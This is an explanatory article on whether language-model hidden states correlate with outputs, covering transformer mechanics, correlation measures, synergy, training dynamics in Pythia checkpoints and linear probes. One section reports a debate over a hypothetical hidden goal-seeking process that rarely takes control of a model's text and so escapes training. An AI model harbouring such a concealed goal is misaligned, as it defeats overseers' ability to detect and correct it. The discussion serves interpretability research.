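# Whether a language model's hidden states are correlated with its outputs

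## What hidden states are and what it means for them to be correlated with outputs

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. To do this, it computes many intermediate results, each a long list of numbers. Researchers call these lists hidden states, or activation vectors. "Hidden" only means that ordinary users don't see them. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record them.

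Whether hidden states are correlated with outputs depends on what "output" and "correlated" mean, and on whether "the hidden state" means all of the numbers or just some of them. The complete hidden state trivially determines the model's output probabilities, because the model computes them from it and from nothing else that varies. Finding out whether one particular part of the hidden state is related to one particular statement requires measurement.

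### From a prompt to the next word

Before a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current chat systems, can process the prompt "The capital of France is", a program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. This prompt would have about five. The model has an embedding matrix with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and it looks up the row for each token in the prompt. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) uses a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 768 numbers per row, which match the dimensions of the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Current models use much longer rows.

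The model now has five vectors, one for each token position. The vector at a position, as it changes from layer to layer, is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds to it in two stages, attention and then feed-forward, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. In the attention stage, an attention head at the position of "is" computes a weight for that position and every earlier one. It multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a learned matrix and adds up the weighted results. If the weight on "France" is large, information about France ends up in the vector at "is". The feed-forward stage works on each position separately. One matrix expands the vector into a longer one, a nonlinear function changes each entry, and a second matrix shrinks the result to the original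 length.

Both stages only ever add to the stream. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update at layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention update) + (feed-forward update).

A hidden state is the vector a language model computes at one layer and one token position. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the vector at the first layer encodes little more than which token is at that position, and later layers enrich it until the model can predict the next token directly from the last layer's vector.

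That final step takes one line. Write h for the last layer's vector at the last position, in this case the one above "is". Then

p = softmax(W_U norm(h)).

The normalisation, norm, rescales the vector to a standard size. The older version, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the entries; many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. W_U is the unembedding matrix, which turns the normalised vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. In some models, as *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) notes, it is the embedding matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that the final values are positive and sum to one.

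Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 6 for "Paris", 4 for "the" and 3 for "located". Softmax gives them probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Before softmax, the software divides the logits by a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the same logits give 63%, 23% and 14%, and as the temperature approaches zero, all of the probability moves to "Paris". The software then draws one token at random according to the resulting probabilities, appends it to the prompt, and runs the model again for the next token.

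At the last layer, a single vector determines p. In a middle layer, the vector at "is" only partly determines p, because attention heads in later layers still draw on the vectors at earlier positions. Only the vectors at all five positions together determine it fully.

### Three things people call the output

The output in the narrow sense is p, the probability distribution over the next token, which the hidden state determines exactly. From here on, "output" means p unless qualified.

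A user reads the sampled text. The model's probability for a whole response is a product with one factor per token, and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) writes each factor as a softmax of the unembedding matrix times the hidden state at that point. Even if every token in a 100-token reply had a probability of 90%, that exact reply would come up only about three times in 100,000. The hidden states determine these probabilities, but the draw also depends on a random number from outside the network. Once the software draws a token, the token becomes part of the input, and every later hidden state can carry information about it. So a hidden state recorded after the draw may predict the text far better than one recorded just before.

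The same prompt can produce different texts even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs continued Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because of rounding. A busy server processes requests in batches of varying size, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the sums. After He rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical. This variation doesn't weaken the connection between hidden states and outputs, because the rounding differences arise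 while the model is computing the hidden states and the logits. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different hidden states, which can change the text when two tokens are almost equally probable.

Most people who ask whether a model's internals match its output mean the answer or claim that the text makes. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "That would be Paris" are different token sequences that give the same answer. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) derives answer probabilities by multiplying token probabilities to get the probability of each complete continuation, then adding the probabilities of continuations that mean the same thing.

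When a model reasons at length before it answers, many sampled tokens separate any one hidden state from the final answer, and a single token can matter a lot. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) found single tokens in GPT-3.5's text after which the model's confidence in a final answer jumped from low to high. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to a small Llama model in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* They took one response, replaced the token at each point with its likely alternatives, let the model finish many times, and tallied the final answers. One problem said that selling a book at 27.50 gives a 10% profit, and asked what profit or loss a price of 25.75 would give. The right answer is a 3% profit. At token 114 the model wrote "loss", and the distribution over final answers swung from "3% profit"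 to "3% loss". Before that token, the hidden states at all positions fixed how likely each answer was, but not which one the model would give.

### Four senses of "correlated"

Statisticians most often use "correlation" to mean the linear correlation coefficient. This is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to +1. For one number in a hidden state and one measure of the output, such as the logit of "yes", it shows whether the logit tends to rise or fall linearly as the number increases. The coefficient is easy to compute but measures only linear relationships, so it can be exactly zero even if the logit is high whenever the number is far from zero in either direction.

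Statistical dependence covers relationships of every shape, and mutual information measures it. Start with entropy, the uncertainty in a quantity, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information between X and Y is the entropy of Y minus the entropy that remains once X is known:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Mutual information measures how much knowing the hidden state would reduce uncertainty about the output, for an ideal observer who could exploit any pattern. It is zero only if the two are independent. Sampling limits how high it can be. In the three-token example, someone who knew the hidden state perfectly would still have about 0.76 bits of uncertainty about which token the software will draw.

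The assumption of an ideal observer is also a weakness of mutual information. A hidden state is a fixed function of the prompt, so it cannot contain information that the prompt lacks. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) makes this point about deterministic models generally. By this measure, the raw text of a hard mathematics problem is as informative about the model's eventual answer as anything in the network. Researchers usually want to know whether the model has processed that information into a usable form, which mutual information does not measure.

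A property is decodable from hidden states if a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict the property from those states, succeeds on examples it has not seen. Zur and colleagues used a linear probe to predict a Llama model's distribution over final answers from its hidden state at a single token. The probe's error, measured as KL divergence (how far apart two distributions are, with zero meaning identical), was 0.11 at layer 8, compared with 0.85 for always assigning all the probability to the most common answer. A probe on a different model's hidden states for the same text had an error of 0.19. Much of the information the probe used was therefore available to any competent model from the text, but the Llama model's own states added some information. The study covered only ten problems.

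Whether information can be decoded from a hidden state depends on the probe as well as the state. A stronger probe may find information that a weaker one misses, but a strong enough probe may compute the answer itself, so researchers compare probes against control tasks. Sion adds that a model may not use the information a probe decodes, and that a failed probe shows only that this probe failed in this setting. Sion tested for traces of the paths a model did not take in small symbolic worlds. In the best-controlled test, decoding reached 52.1% where guessing gives 50%. That difference is well within chance, but Sion does not conclude that the model lacks such representations.

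Part of a hidden state has a causal effect on the output if changing it, then letting the rest of the computation run, changes the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between necessary and sufficient parts. A part is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. It is sufficient if inserting it alone into a run that lacks the relevant information produces the behaviour.

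These four range from a one-line calculation to an experiment on the running model, but meeting a more demanding one does not always imply meeting the less demanding ones. A nonzero linear correlation implies dependence, but dependence does not guarantee that a given probe will succeed, and a probe's success does not guarantee a causal effect. A part of the hidden state can also have a large causal effect on the answer while showing no correlation with it.

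### Two units that fix an answer together

A hypothetical model has two hidden units, a and b. Across the prompts in a test set, each unit is +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the other. The model's answer is scored as y = ab, where +1 means "yes" and −1 means "no".

The average of a is zero, so its covariance with the answer is the average of a × ab. Since a² is always 1, that is the average of b, which is zero. The linear correlation is therefore zero, and a has no nonlinear relationship with the answer either. The answer is "yes" when b equals a, which happens half the time whether a is +1 or −1, so the mutual information between a and the answer is zero bits. By symmetry, the same is true of b. Together, however, the two units determine the answer, so they carry one bit of information about it.

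| Measure | One unit alone | Both units |
|---|---|---|
| Linear correlation with the answer | 0 | 0 for every weighted sum of the two |
| Mutual information with the answer | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Best probe accuracy | 50% | 75% with a linear threshold, 100% if the probe can multiply |
| Effect of flipping the sign | the answer reverses every time | the answer never changes |

Flipping either unit reverses the answer on every prompt, but a researcher who checked the units one at a time would find nothing by the first three measures and conclude that neither mattered. So a unit's lack of correlation with the answer does not support the claim that the hidden state is unrelated to the answer, or even that the unit is irrelevant.

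Information theorists call this synergy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide the information that two sources carry about a target into unique information, which only one source has, redundant information, which both have, and synergy, which is available only from the two together. Under a common definition, the redundant part is the smaller of the two sources' separate amounts. Both amounts are zero here, so nothing is redundant or unique to either unit, and the whole bit is synergy. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) constructs one bit of synergy in the same way. One source holds a message bit scrambled by a noise bit, and the other holds the noise bit, so recovering the message requires both.

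The zeros depend on the choice of test prompts. If the mechanism stays the same but b is +1 on nine out of ten prompts, a has a correlation of 0.8 with the answer and carries about 0.53 bits of information about it, while b is still uncorrelated with the answer and carries no information about it. Correlation, mutual information and probe accuracy all depend on both the model and the set of prompts. On a single prompt, the hidden state takes one fixed value, so there is no variation to correlate with the output.

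The zeros also depend on how we divide the hidden state into parts. We can replace a and b with their sum and difference, which rotates the axes by 45 degrees and rescales them. The sum is +2 or −2 whenever the answer is "yes" and 0 whenever it is "no", so it gives the full bit of information about the answer, although its linear correlation with the answer is still zero. The choice of axes in a real residual stream is mostly a convention because, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation there singles out individual coordinates. Even in the feed-forward layers, where individual units do have a special status, many units respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have therefore moved from single units towards directions, which are weighted combinations of many units.

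Trained models contain synergy, though the evidence is less direct than in the toy case. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, recorded how strongly each attention head was active at each token of 100-token responses. They then measured how much information pairs of heads jointly carried about their later activity, beyond what each head carried separately. Relative to redundancy, synergy was highest in the middle layers across several model families. In snapshots of Pythia-1B from throughout its training, this pattern was absent at the start and emerged as training went on. Disabling the most synergistic heads changed the models' behaviour more than disabling heads in random order. The synergy measurements reduce each head's activity at a token to a single strength, consider only pairs, and concern the heads'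 own later activity rather than any answer. The results make it likely that checking units one at a time misses information in real networks, but they don't measure how much it misses about a given answer.

A claim about whether hidden states are correlated with outputs must specify a part of the hidden state (a unit or direction, at some layer and token position), an output (the next-token distribution, the sampled text or the answer), a set of prompts and a measure of correlation.

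## Why structure and training should tie hidden states to the output

Even before any measurement, the way a language model's layers connect guarantees that all the hidden states at a layer, taken together, are related to the output. Training also gives a reason to expect particular parts of those hidden states to be related to the output, but this reason is weaker and has exceptions.

### Nothing else reaches the later layers

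The vectors at all positions of a layer together determine the output, because the later layers receive nothing else that depends on the prompt. For the five tokens of "The capital of France is",

p = F(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4, h_5),

where F stands for all the computation from the next layer to the softmax. (If a model also fed the token embeddings directly into later layers, F would need them as extra arguments.)

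If a model's predictions change with the prompt at all, its hidden states at every layer are statistically dependent on its output. These vectors determine p completely, so if they were independent of p, p would have to be independent of itself, which is possible only for a quantity that never varies. The model would then give "Paris" the same probability after "The capital of France is" as after "My cat likes to".

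In longer texts, the hidden states at earlier tokens also feed into the computation of later ones, such as from token 18 to token 40. People sometimes doubt this because they have heard that a language model keeps no state from one token to the next. The model is a function from text to probabilities, and it could start from scratch for every token, but software usually saves work by storing the quantities that attention needs from earlier positions. Recomputing them would give the same results, apart from rounding, because attention at each position doesn't use later tokens.

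One reply is that this correlation is trivial, because everything a model writes depends on its internal state, whatever the words mean. Suppose a developer retrains a model that refuses requests with "I can't help with that" to write "I'm not comfortable with that" instead. The hidden states determine the new wording as completely as they determined the old one, but the change is no evidence that the model now has anything like discomfort.

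The reply is correct. The structural argument also applies to a network with random weights that has never processed any text. Nor does it show which positions and directions matter for a given answer, since a function can ignore most of its inputs.

### What the loss requires of the last layer

Training distinguishes a language model from a random network. In pretraining, the model computes p, its probability distribution over the next token, at every position of a large body of text. The loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the average loss.

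The effect is easiest to work out for the unembedding. Let h be the last layer's vector after normalisation, and let w_v be the row of the unembedding matrix for token v, so that the logit of v is z_v = w_v · h. If the true next token is y, the loss is

−log p_y = −z_y + log(sum of e^(z_u) over all tokens u).

The derivative of the second term with respect to z_v is p_v. The first term contributes −1 if v is the true next token and nothing otherwise. Write 1_v for a quantity that is 1 when v comes next and 0 when it doesn't. The derivative of the loss with respect to z_v is then p_v − 1_v, and the average gradient for the row w_v is

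E[(p_v − 1_v) h],

where E is the average over the training text. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of this. The resulting motion, which He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, use to explain how the unembedding develops, is that each example pulls the true token's row towards the hidden state and pushes every other row away from it.

When the pulls and pushes balance, the gradient is zero and

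E[p_v h] = E[1_v h].

Now pick any direction u in the last layer and let s = u · h be the hidden state's component along it. The balance implies that E[p_v s] = E[1_v s]. If the hidden state also has a component that is the same nonzero number in every context, applying the equation to that component gives E[p_v] = E[1_v], so the model's average probability for v equals how often v occurs. Subtracting the product of the averages from each side then gives

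Cov(p_v, s) = Cov(1_v, s).

The hidden state's value along a direction in the last layer has the same covariance with the model's probability for a token as with whether that token actually comes next.

Suppose a direction has the value +1 in half of all contexts and −1 in the other half, perhaps because it encodes whether the subject is plural. In the training text, "are" comes next in 30% of the +1 contexts and 10% of the −1 contexts. Then E[1_v s] is half of 0.30 minus half of 0.10, or 0.10. For E[p_v s] to be 0.10 as well, the model's average probability for "are" must be 20 percentage points higher in the +1 contexts. If the hidden state also has a constant component, the overall average must be 20%, so the two averages must be exactly 30% and 10%. If the model's output did not depend on this direction or anything correlated with it, the gradient would not be zero, and training would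 still be changing the row for "are".

This constraint is real but narrow. The equation allows directions that are unrelated to the output, because a direction that has no covariance with any next token in the text has none with the output either. It also constrains only averages, so the model could give "are" a probability of 60% in some of the +1 contexts and 0% in others. And because it concerns only linear covariance, it would not reveal a relationship like the one in the earlier example, where units a and b determine the answer only together.

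*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) proves more generally that, for any weight in any such model, the gradient depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, scaled by how strongly that weight affects each log-probability. A model that matches the true probabilities everywhere therefore has zero gradient. However, a model can also have zero gradient while making errors, provided that no small change to its weights would reduce them.

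### Where the equation stops holding

The equation covers only the last layer. For a weight matrix in a middle layer, zero gradient means that the product of the incoming hidden state and the backpropagated error signal averages to zero. That error signal depends on all the later layers, so we can't derive a simple statement about p_v from it. The equation also holds only on average over the training text, so we can infer little from it about unusual prompts.

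The constant component is not always present. In some models, the final LayerNorm rescales each entry and then adds a learned shift. The entries sum to zero before rescaling, so one weighted sum of the results is the same in every context, and this normally supplies the constant. With RMSNorm, the constant isn't guaranteed. (The 20-point difference in the example doesn't depend on the constant, because s averages zero.) In models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, each row receives gradients from both uses, and only the sum of those gradients has to be zero.

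Weight decay, a standard part of training, shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In plain gradient descent with decay strength λ, the balance becomes E[1_v h] − E[p_v h] = λw_v, so the output varies slightly less with the hidden state than the actual next tokens do. This correction is minor when λ is small.

The most doubtful condition is convergence, because developers stop training on a schedule rather than when the gradient reaches zero. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence that pretrained models get close enough to convergence in some respects. It uses the probabilities of answers rather than tokens, and defines the model's confidence as the probability of its most likely answer. The model is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

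They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when its loss can't be lowered by raising or lowering the probability of its top answer based on the confidence alone. For example, if a model were right only 60% of the time at 70% confidence, making every phrasing of its top answer slightly less likely in those cases would reduce its loss. They assume that pretraining makes all the improvements of this kind that the model could easily learn. This is much weaker than assuming that the whole gradient is zero.

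To make such a correction, a model has to adjust its first token, so something in its hidden states must already reflect how likely each answer is. A model should therefore be calibrated when it can compute its own distribution over answers before it starts writing, and may not be otherwise. Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all models with only pretraining were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with under a billion parameters. They were poorly calibrated on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step first. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-on weights for five Qwen models to predict the distribution over answers directly from the question. The models tended to be better calibrated where this prediction was closer to their actual distribution.

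The full mechanism remains a conjecture, since only the equivalence has a complete proof. It also doesn't cover most of the models people talk to, because developers train those further with rewards or comparisons between answers, and those objectives lack the term 1_v that the derivation relies on. In one family based on Mistral-7B, Nakkiran and colleagues found that a version trained on preferences was significantly miscalibrated, while the pretrained model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated. The last layer is still connected to the output after further training, but there is no longer a reason for the connection to have the strength that real text would give it.

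### Weights that the loss never reaches

Some parts of the network might also compute something that never influences a prediction. The weights in such a part do not affect the loss, so their gradient is exactly zero and only weight decay changes them.

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, each training step multiplies unused weights by 1 − 0.00003. After 100,000 steps, about 5% of their original size remains. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which weakens the decay. If the learning rate falls steadily to zero over the same run, about 22% remains. So decay removes unused weights slowly and incompletely, and it has no effect on weights that some training recipes exempt from it.

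However, almost every weight in a transformer has some path to the loss. Even if no later layer reads a direction in the residual stream, writing to that direction makes the vector longer. Normalisation divides by that length, which slightly shrinks every other component. A large unused component therefore raises the loss slightly, so training has a gradient that can reduce it.

Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, turn the idea of a contest between gradients and decay into a theory of hidden layers. They consider a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W to give a hidden state h, and write g for minus the gradient of the loss with respect to h. Because each training batch gives a slightly different gradient, training shakes the weights, and this noise spreads the hidden states out in the directions where g is large. Weight decay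 shrinks them in every direction. Once the two effects balance, and learning has otherwise finished, the theory predicts

E[hhᵀ] ∝ E[ggᵀ] ∝ WWᵀ.

The matrix hhᵀ measures how far a hidden state extends in each direction, and ggᵀ measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in each direction. If the two matrices were exactly proportional, hidden states would extend only in directions that affect the loss, and furthest in those that affect it most.

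The proof makes the strong assumptions that the lengths of h and g barely vary between inputs, that the relevant averages have stopped changing, and that the network is at a local minimum. The relations held to a significant degree in the last two layers of an image classifier, but Ziyin and colleagues think it highly unlikely that they hold perfectly in every layer of a network. When only some of them hold, the simple proportionality is replaced by relations between powers of the matrices. In one such combination, the hidden states going into a layer extend furthest in the directions to which the loss is least sensitive. The theory explains why training tends to remove idle content, but it doesn't rule out idle content in a particular language model.

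### Could a large model have spare neurons?

The online essay *No, really, it predicts next tokens* makes an extreme version of the argument from training. It argues that training has tuned every part of a language model for next-token prediction, so any hidden goal or calculation that did not improve predictions would be extra machinery with no benefit. The essay is by a self-described non-expert, but many people share its intuition.

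One objection is that large networks seem to have more capacity than they need, since developers can often train a small model to imitate a large one with little loss of quality. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, some parts of a network happen to start out close to something useful, and training develops those. In the version relevant here, training only keeps the other parts from interfering. Gradient descent adjusts every weight that affects the loss, but it may adjust some of them just to make them harmless.

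Gradient descent can also get stuck, because it only makes small changes. If the same neurons compute something useful and something irrelevant, every small change that weakens the irrelevant computation may also damage the useful one. An extreme example is a network that runs an encrypted program, where a slight change to any piece turns the whole program into nonsense. Training is very unlikely to produce such a network, but the example shows that a network could contain structures that small changes can't improve.

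Computation that rarely affects the output is a more realistic worry. One commenter on the essay imagined a goal-seeking process that runs at every token but has only a one-in-a-trillion chance per token of taking control of the text. In a training run of 15 trillion tokens, it would take control about 15 times, too few for the gradient to have much effect on it. The hidden states would then contain calculations that almost never show up in the output.

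The essay's author replied that a feature develops in training only if it improves predictions as it is added or arises by chance, and that neither route would plausibly produce such machinery. The commenter answered that the machinery might already be there because it helps prediction. Training text contains plenty of writing by people pursuing goals, and predicting it may require simulating them. Only the mechanism that triggers the simulation at the wrong moment would have to arise by chance.

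Both sides rely on intuition rather than experiments. The author's reply is persuasive against the idea of a large structure that never helps with anything, since such a structure would have to form without any reward and then survive decay. The reply is much weaker against the idea that the model reuses something helpful in the wrong context, which requires no large idle structure. Neither argument affects the structural point, because the output would still be a function of all the hidden states, including those that carry the rarely used process.

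Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) observe in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that many of a network's parameters play no part in the computation it implements. They call a network degenerate when many different parameter settings implement the same function. For example, an attention head applies two matrices in succession, and only their product affects the output, so both matrices can change in compensating ways without altering any prediction.

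Degeneracy of this kind doesn't mean that the hidden states are idle. After the two matrices change, the numbers inside the head are different, but they determine its contribution as fully as before. The other sources of degeneracy that Bushnaq and colleagues identify also have different consequences for hidden states:

- The activations in a layer may vary in fewer directions than the layer has. Weights that read the missing directions do nothing, but no hidden state varies there, so there is nothing to be uncorrelated with the output.
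- The gradients passed back to a layer may cover fewer directions than it has. Hidden states can then vary in the remaining directions with little or no effect on the output. The last layer has directions like this, which the unembedding maps to almost nothing.
- Several units of the kind that output zero for negative inputs may switch on for exactly the same examples. This makes some of their parameters interchangeable, even though the units may all affect the output.

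Only the second of these leaves room for hidden content that is unrelated to the output.

How many parameters matter also depends on how large a change in behaviour we care about, because a part of a network can be irrelevant at one tolerance but relevant at a smaller one. Bushnaq and colleagues define an effective parameter count that depends on this tolerance. Their simplest example has one parameter w and the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is very small. If we tolerate fairly large changes in the loss, only the w⁴ term is noticeable, and w counts as half a parameter. Once the tolerance is small enough, the c²w² term dominates and w counts as a whole parameter.

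Researchers improved the loss of a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic by removing some of its parts. Training may not yet have finished clearing those parts away. Removing them changed the output, so they did affect it, but they made it worse. So even if a part affects the output, that doesn't show that training put it there for that purpose.

### When the loss presses on a concept

Researchers can follow this process in models whose developers published checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model saved throughout training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, to study when the next-token loss becomes sensitive to the directions that encode a particular concept.

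They first trained linear probes to predict the concept from hidden states, and took the directions that the probes used as the concept's subspace. They then computed g, the gradient of the loss at a token position with respect to the hidden state at that position, and measured what share of its squared length lay within the subspace. This uses the same matrix, E[ggᵀ], that appears in the theory of Ziyin and colleagues. A random subspace with k of the d available dimensions would capture a share of k/d on average, so they define

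engagement = log₂(observed share ÷ (k/d)).

A probe may succeed partly by memorising a label for each word, so the calculation was repeated with a control task in which every word type gets a random label. Concept Energy is the engagement for the real concept minus the engagement for the control. Suppose a concept's subspace has 10 of 1,000 dimensions and captures 8% of the squared gradient, eight times the 1% expected by chance. Its engagement is log₂ 8 = 3. If a control subspace of the same size captures 2%, its engagement is log₂ 2 = 1, and the Concept Energy is 2. This means the loss is four times as sensitive, measured by squared gradient, to the concept's directions as to the control's.

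Wang and colleagues tracked 12 concepts across 19 checkpoints. Five described how common a word or short sequence is, four described grammar, such as part of speech, and three described meaning, such as whether a word names a person or a place. In the larger model, the loss was more sensitive to the concept's direction than to the controls' directions (positive Concept Energy) in 59% of measurements during the first 32 training steps and in 90% from step 64 onwards.

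They also compared the first clear peak in Concept Energy with the steepest rise in decodability, which they measured as the probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control. The peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. That order fits the idea that pressure from the loss shapes the hidden states, after which a probe can read the concept more easily. But it depends heavily on which moment counts as the arrival of the pressure:

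| Moment taken as the energy event | Pythia-410M: before / same time / after | Pythia-1B: before / same time / after |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest peak | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of all positive energy accumulated | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

The first peak is a reasonable marker of when pressure begins, but the last row shows that much of the pressure occurs during or after the main rise in decodability. Nearly half of the individual layers had more than one peak. For some concepts, the loss remained sensitive to the relevant directions long after the probes stopped improving.

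Wang and colleagues warn against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept. A probe's directions may encode something that only accompanies the concept, and measuring the loss's sensitivity is different from measuring a change in the output. The method also uses only the loss at the same position as the hidden state, so it would miss training pressure to keep information at that position for later words.

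Their results also show that information can remain decodable from the hidden states even as the output reflects it less closely. Early in training, the models' outputs approached the overall frequencies of words in a reference text. The match was closest at step 256 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger one, after which the outputs moved away from those frequencies as the models learned to use more context. Probes could still read word frequency from the hidden states just as well.

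Subject-verb agreement showed a delay in the other direction. In Pythia-410M, the probe for whether the upcoming verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around step 297, and Concept Energy peaked around step 357, close enough to count as the same time. The model's preference for grammatical sentences improved fastest later, around step 1,414.

### The unembedding has to learn too

One possible reason for that delay is that the unembedding is still developing. A logit is the product of a hidden state and a row of the unembedding, so it can change because either of them changes. Between two checkpoints,

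Δz_v = Δh · w_v + h · Δw_v + Δh · Δw_v.

A hidden state may clearly separate singular from plural subjects, but the output will show the difference only if the unembedding matrix's rows for "is" and "are" differ along the same direction. The rows are random at the start of training, so there is no reason to expect them to differ that way.

At 32 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues trained probes to read the subject's number from the final hidden state, and checked whether the model's output gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one. By step 512, the probe was close to perfect while the output was still at chance. Unembeddings from other intermediate checkpoints did no better on the same hidden states. Probes given only the prompt's tokens, or random numbers in place of hidden states, stayed near chance, so the probe was not solving the task by itself.

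In three Pythia models, the unembedding changed most between about step 512 and step 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. The late improvement in agreement that Wang and colleagues found came within this period, around step 1,414. In the smallest of the three models, the unembedding's rows for words of the same broad category, such as animals, also became distinguishable from other rows at about this time. All 35 categories that He and colleagues tested met their criterion by step 1,000.

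They also combined hidden states from one checkpoint with the unembedding from another. For Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 256, replacing their own unembedding with the one from step 1,000 lowered the next-token loss by 1.50 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). This raises the probability of the true token about 4.5-fold on a geometric average. For hidden states from step 512, the same replacement lowered the loss by only 0.15 nats. The early hidden states therefore contained much information about the next token that the model's own unembedding could not yet turn into probabilities.

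After "The keys to the cabinet", the model at training step 1,000 preferred "is". Replacing its unembedding with the one from the end of training, while keeping the hidden state the same, switched the preference to "are". Across a set of such sentences, the final unembedding raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. But when He and colleagues rotated the final unembedding to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. The gain depends on how the two sets of axes line up, so the switch doesn't by itself show that a better-organised unembedding would have produced the right verb.

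Comparing checkpoints can't separate the effect of the unembedding's learning speed from everything else that changes during training. He and colleagues therefore trained models with 31 million parameters on the same data in the same order, changing only the unembedding's learning rate. They then broke the unembedding down into directions shared by groups of tokens. The typical direction reached its greatest strength at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate and step 32 with four times the normal rate. Halving the warm-up period, during which the overall learning rate rises to its maximum, had no visible effect on the timing.

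In these runs, He and colleagues compared what a probe could decode about how common the next token was with what the output expressed. Early in training, the gap between the two was largest in the run with the slow unembedding. It closed by step 2,048 in that run and by step 1,024 in the others. This is more direct evidence that how fast the unembedding learns affects when information in hidden states appears in the output, although changing that speed also changed the hidden states.

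The delay had little lasting effect on the loss. After 0.27 billion tokens, the loss with the fast unembedding was 1.20 nats below the normal run and 2.08 below the slow one, but after 10 billion tokens the losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. In the larger Pythia models too, the lag was greatest early in training, and on several tasks the output caught up with the probes. The gradient argument predicts that the rows should move in this direction. The learning-rate result comes from one run per setting at a single small model size, where the unembedding held about 42% of all parameters. It holds about 10% in Pythia-1B, where the effect of its learning rate is unknown.

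## Predicting properties of the output from hidden states with probes

The Pythia experiments used probes to track what hidden states contained at each stage of training. A probe's success is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a hidden state nearly always contains enough information to identify the entire prompt. What researchers can learn about the model from a probe's score therefore depends on what they compare it with.

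### From a prompt to a probe score

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, followed the usual steps to test whether a linear probe could predict the length of a model's answer before the model started writing it.

To train a probe, researchers first choose which token position and layer to take hidden states from. The last token of the prompt is a common choice, because attention gives it access to the whole prompt and the model hasn't yet sampled anything. Many studies fit a separate probe at each layer, but Merzouk and colleagues joined the hidden states from all layers into one long vector h. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems, recorded h for each, and labelled it with the number of tokens in the model's answer. They dropped the 0.3% of answers that reached the 1,024-token limit.

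The probe was a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant, w · h + b, with w and b chosen to make the squared error small. On 1,319 problems not used to fit it, its predictions were off by 42.3 tokens on average. Always guessing the median length gave an error of 58.7 tokens.

The probe needs to be tested on unseen problems because the joined vector has about 135,000 numbers, so the probe has far more weights than training examples and could fit almost any set of labels. Reporting the best test score among many layers also inflates the result. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this with nested cross-validation, which selects the layer using only the training data.

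Most probes predict a category instead of a number. For a property that is either present (y = 1) or absent (y = 0), logistic regression computes

P(y = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b))).

Training adjusts w and b to lower the same loss as in pretraining, with two options instead of a whole vocabulary. A simpler method takes the difference of means,

w = (average h with the property) − (average h without it),

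and uses w · h as the score. This works with very few examples, but it takes no account of how the numbers in h vary together. Logistic regression can learn to discount a direction that separates the two groups but also varies a lot for unrelated reasons.

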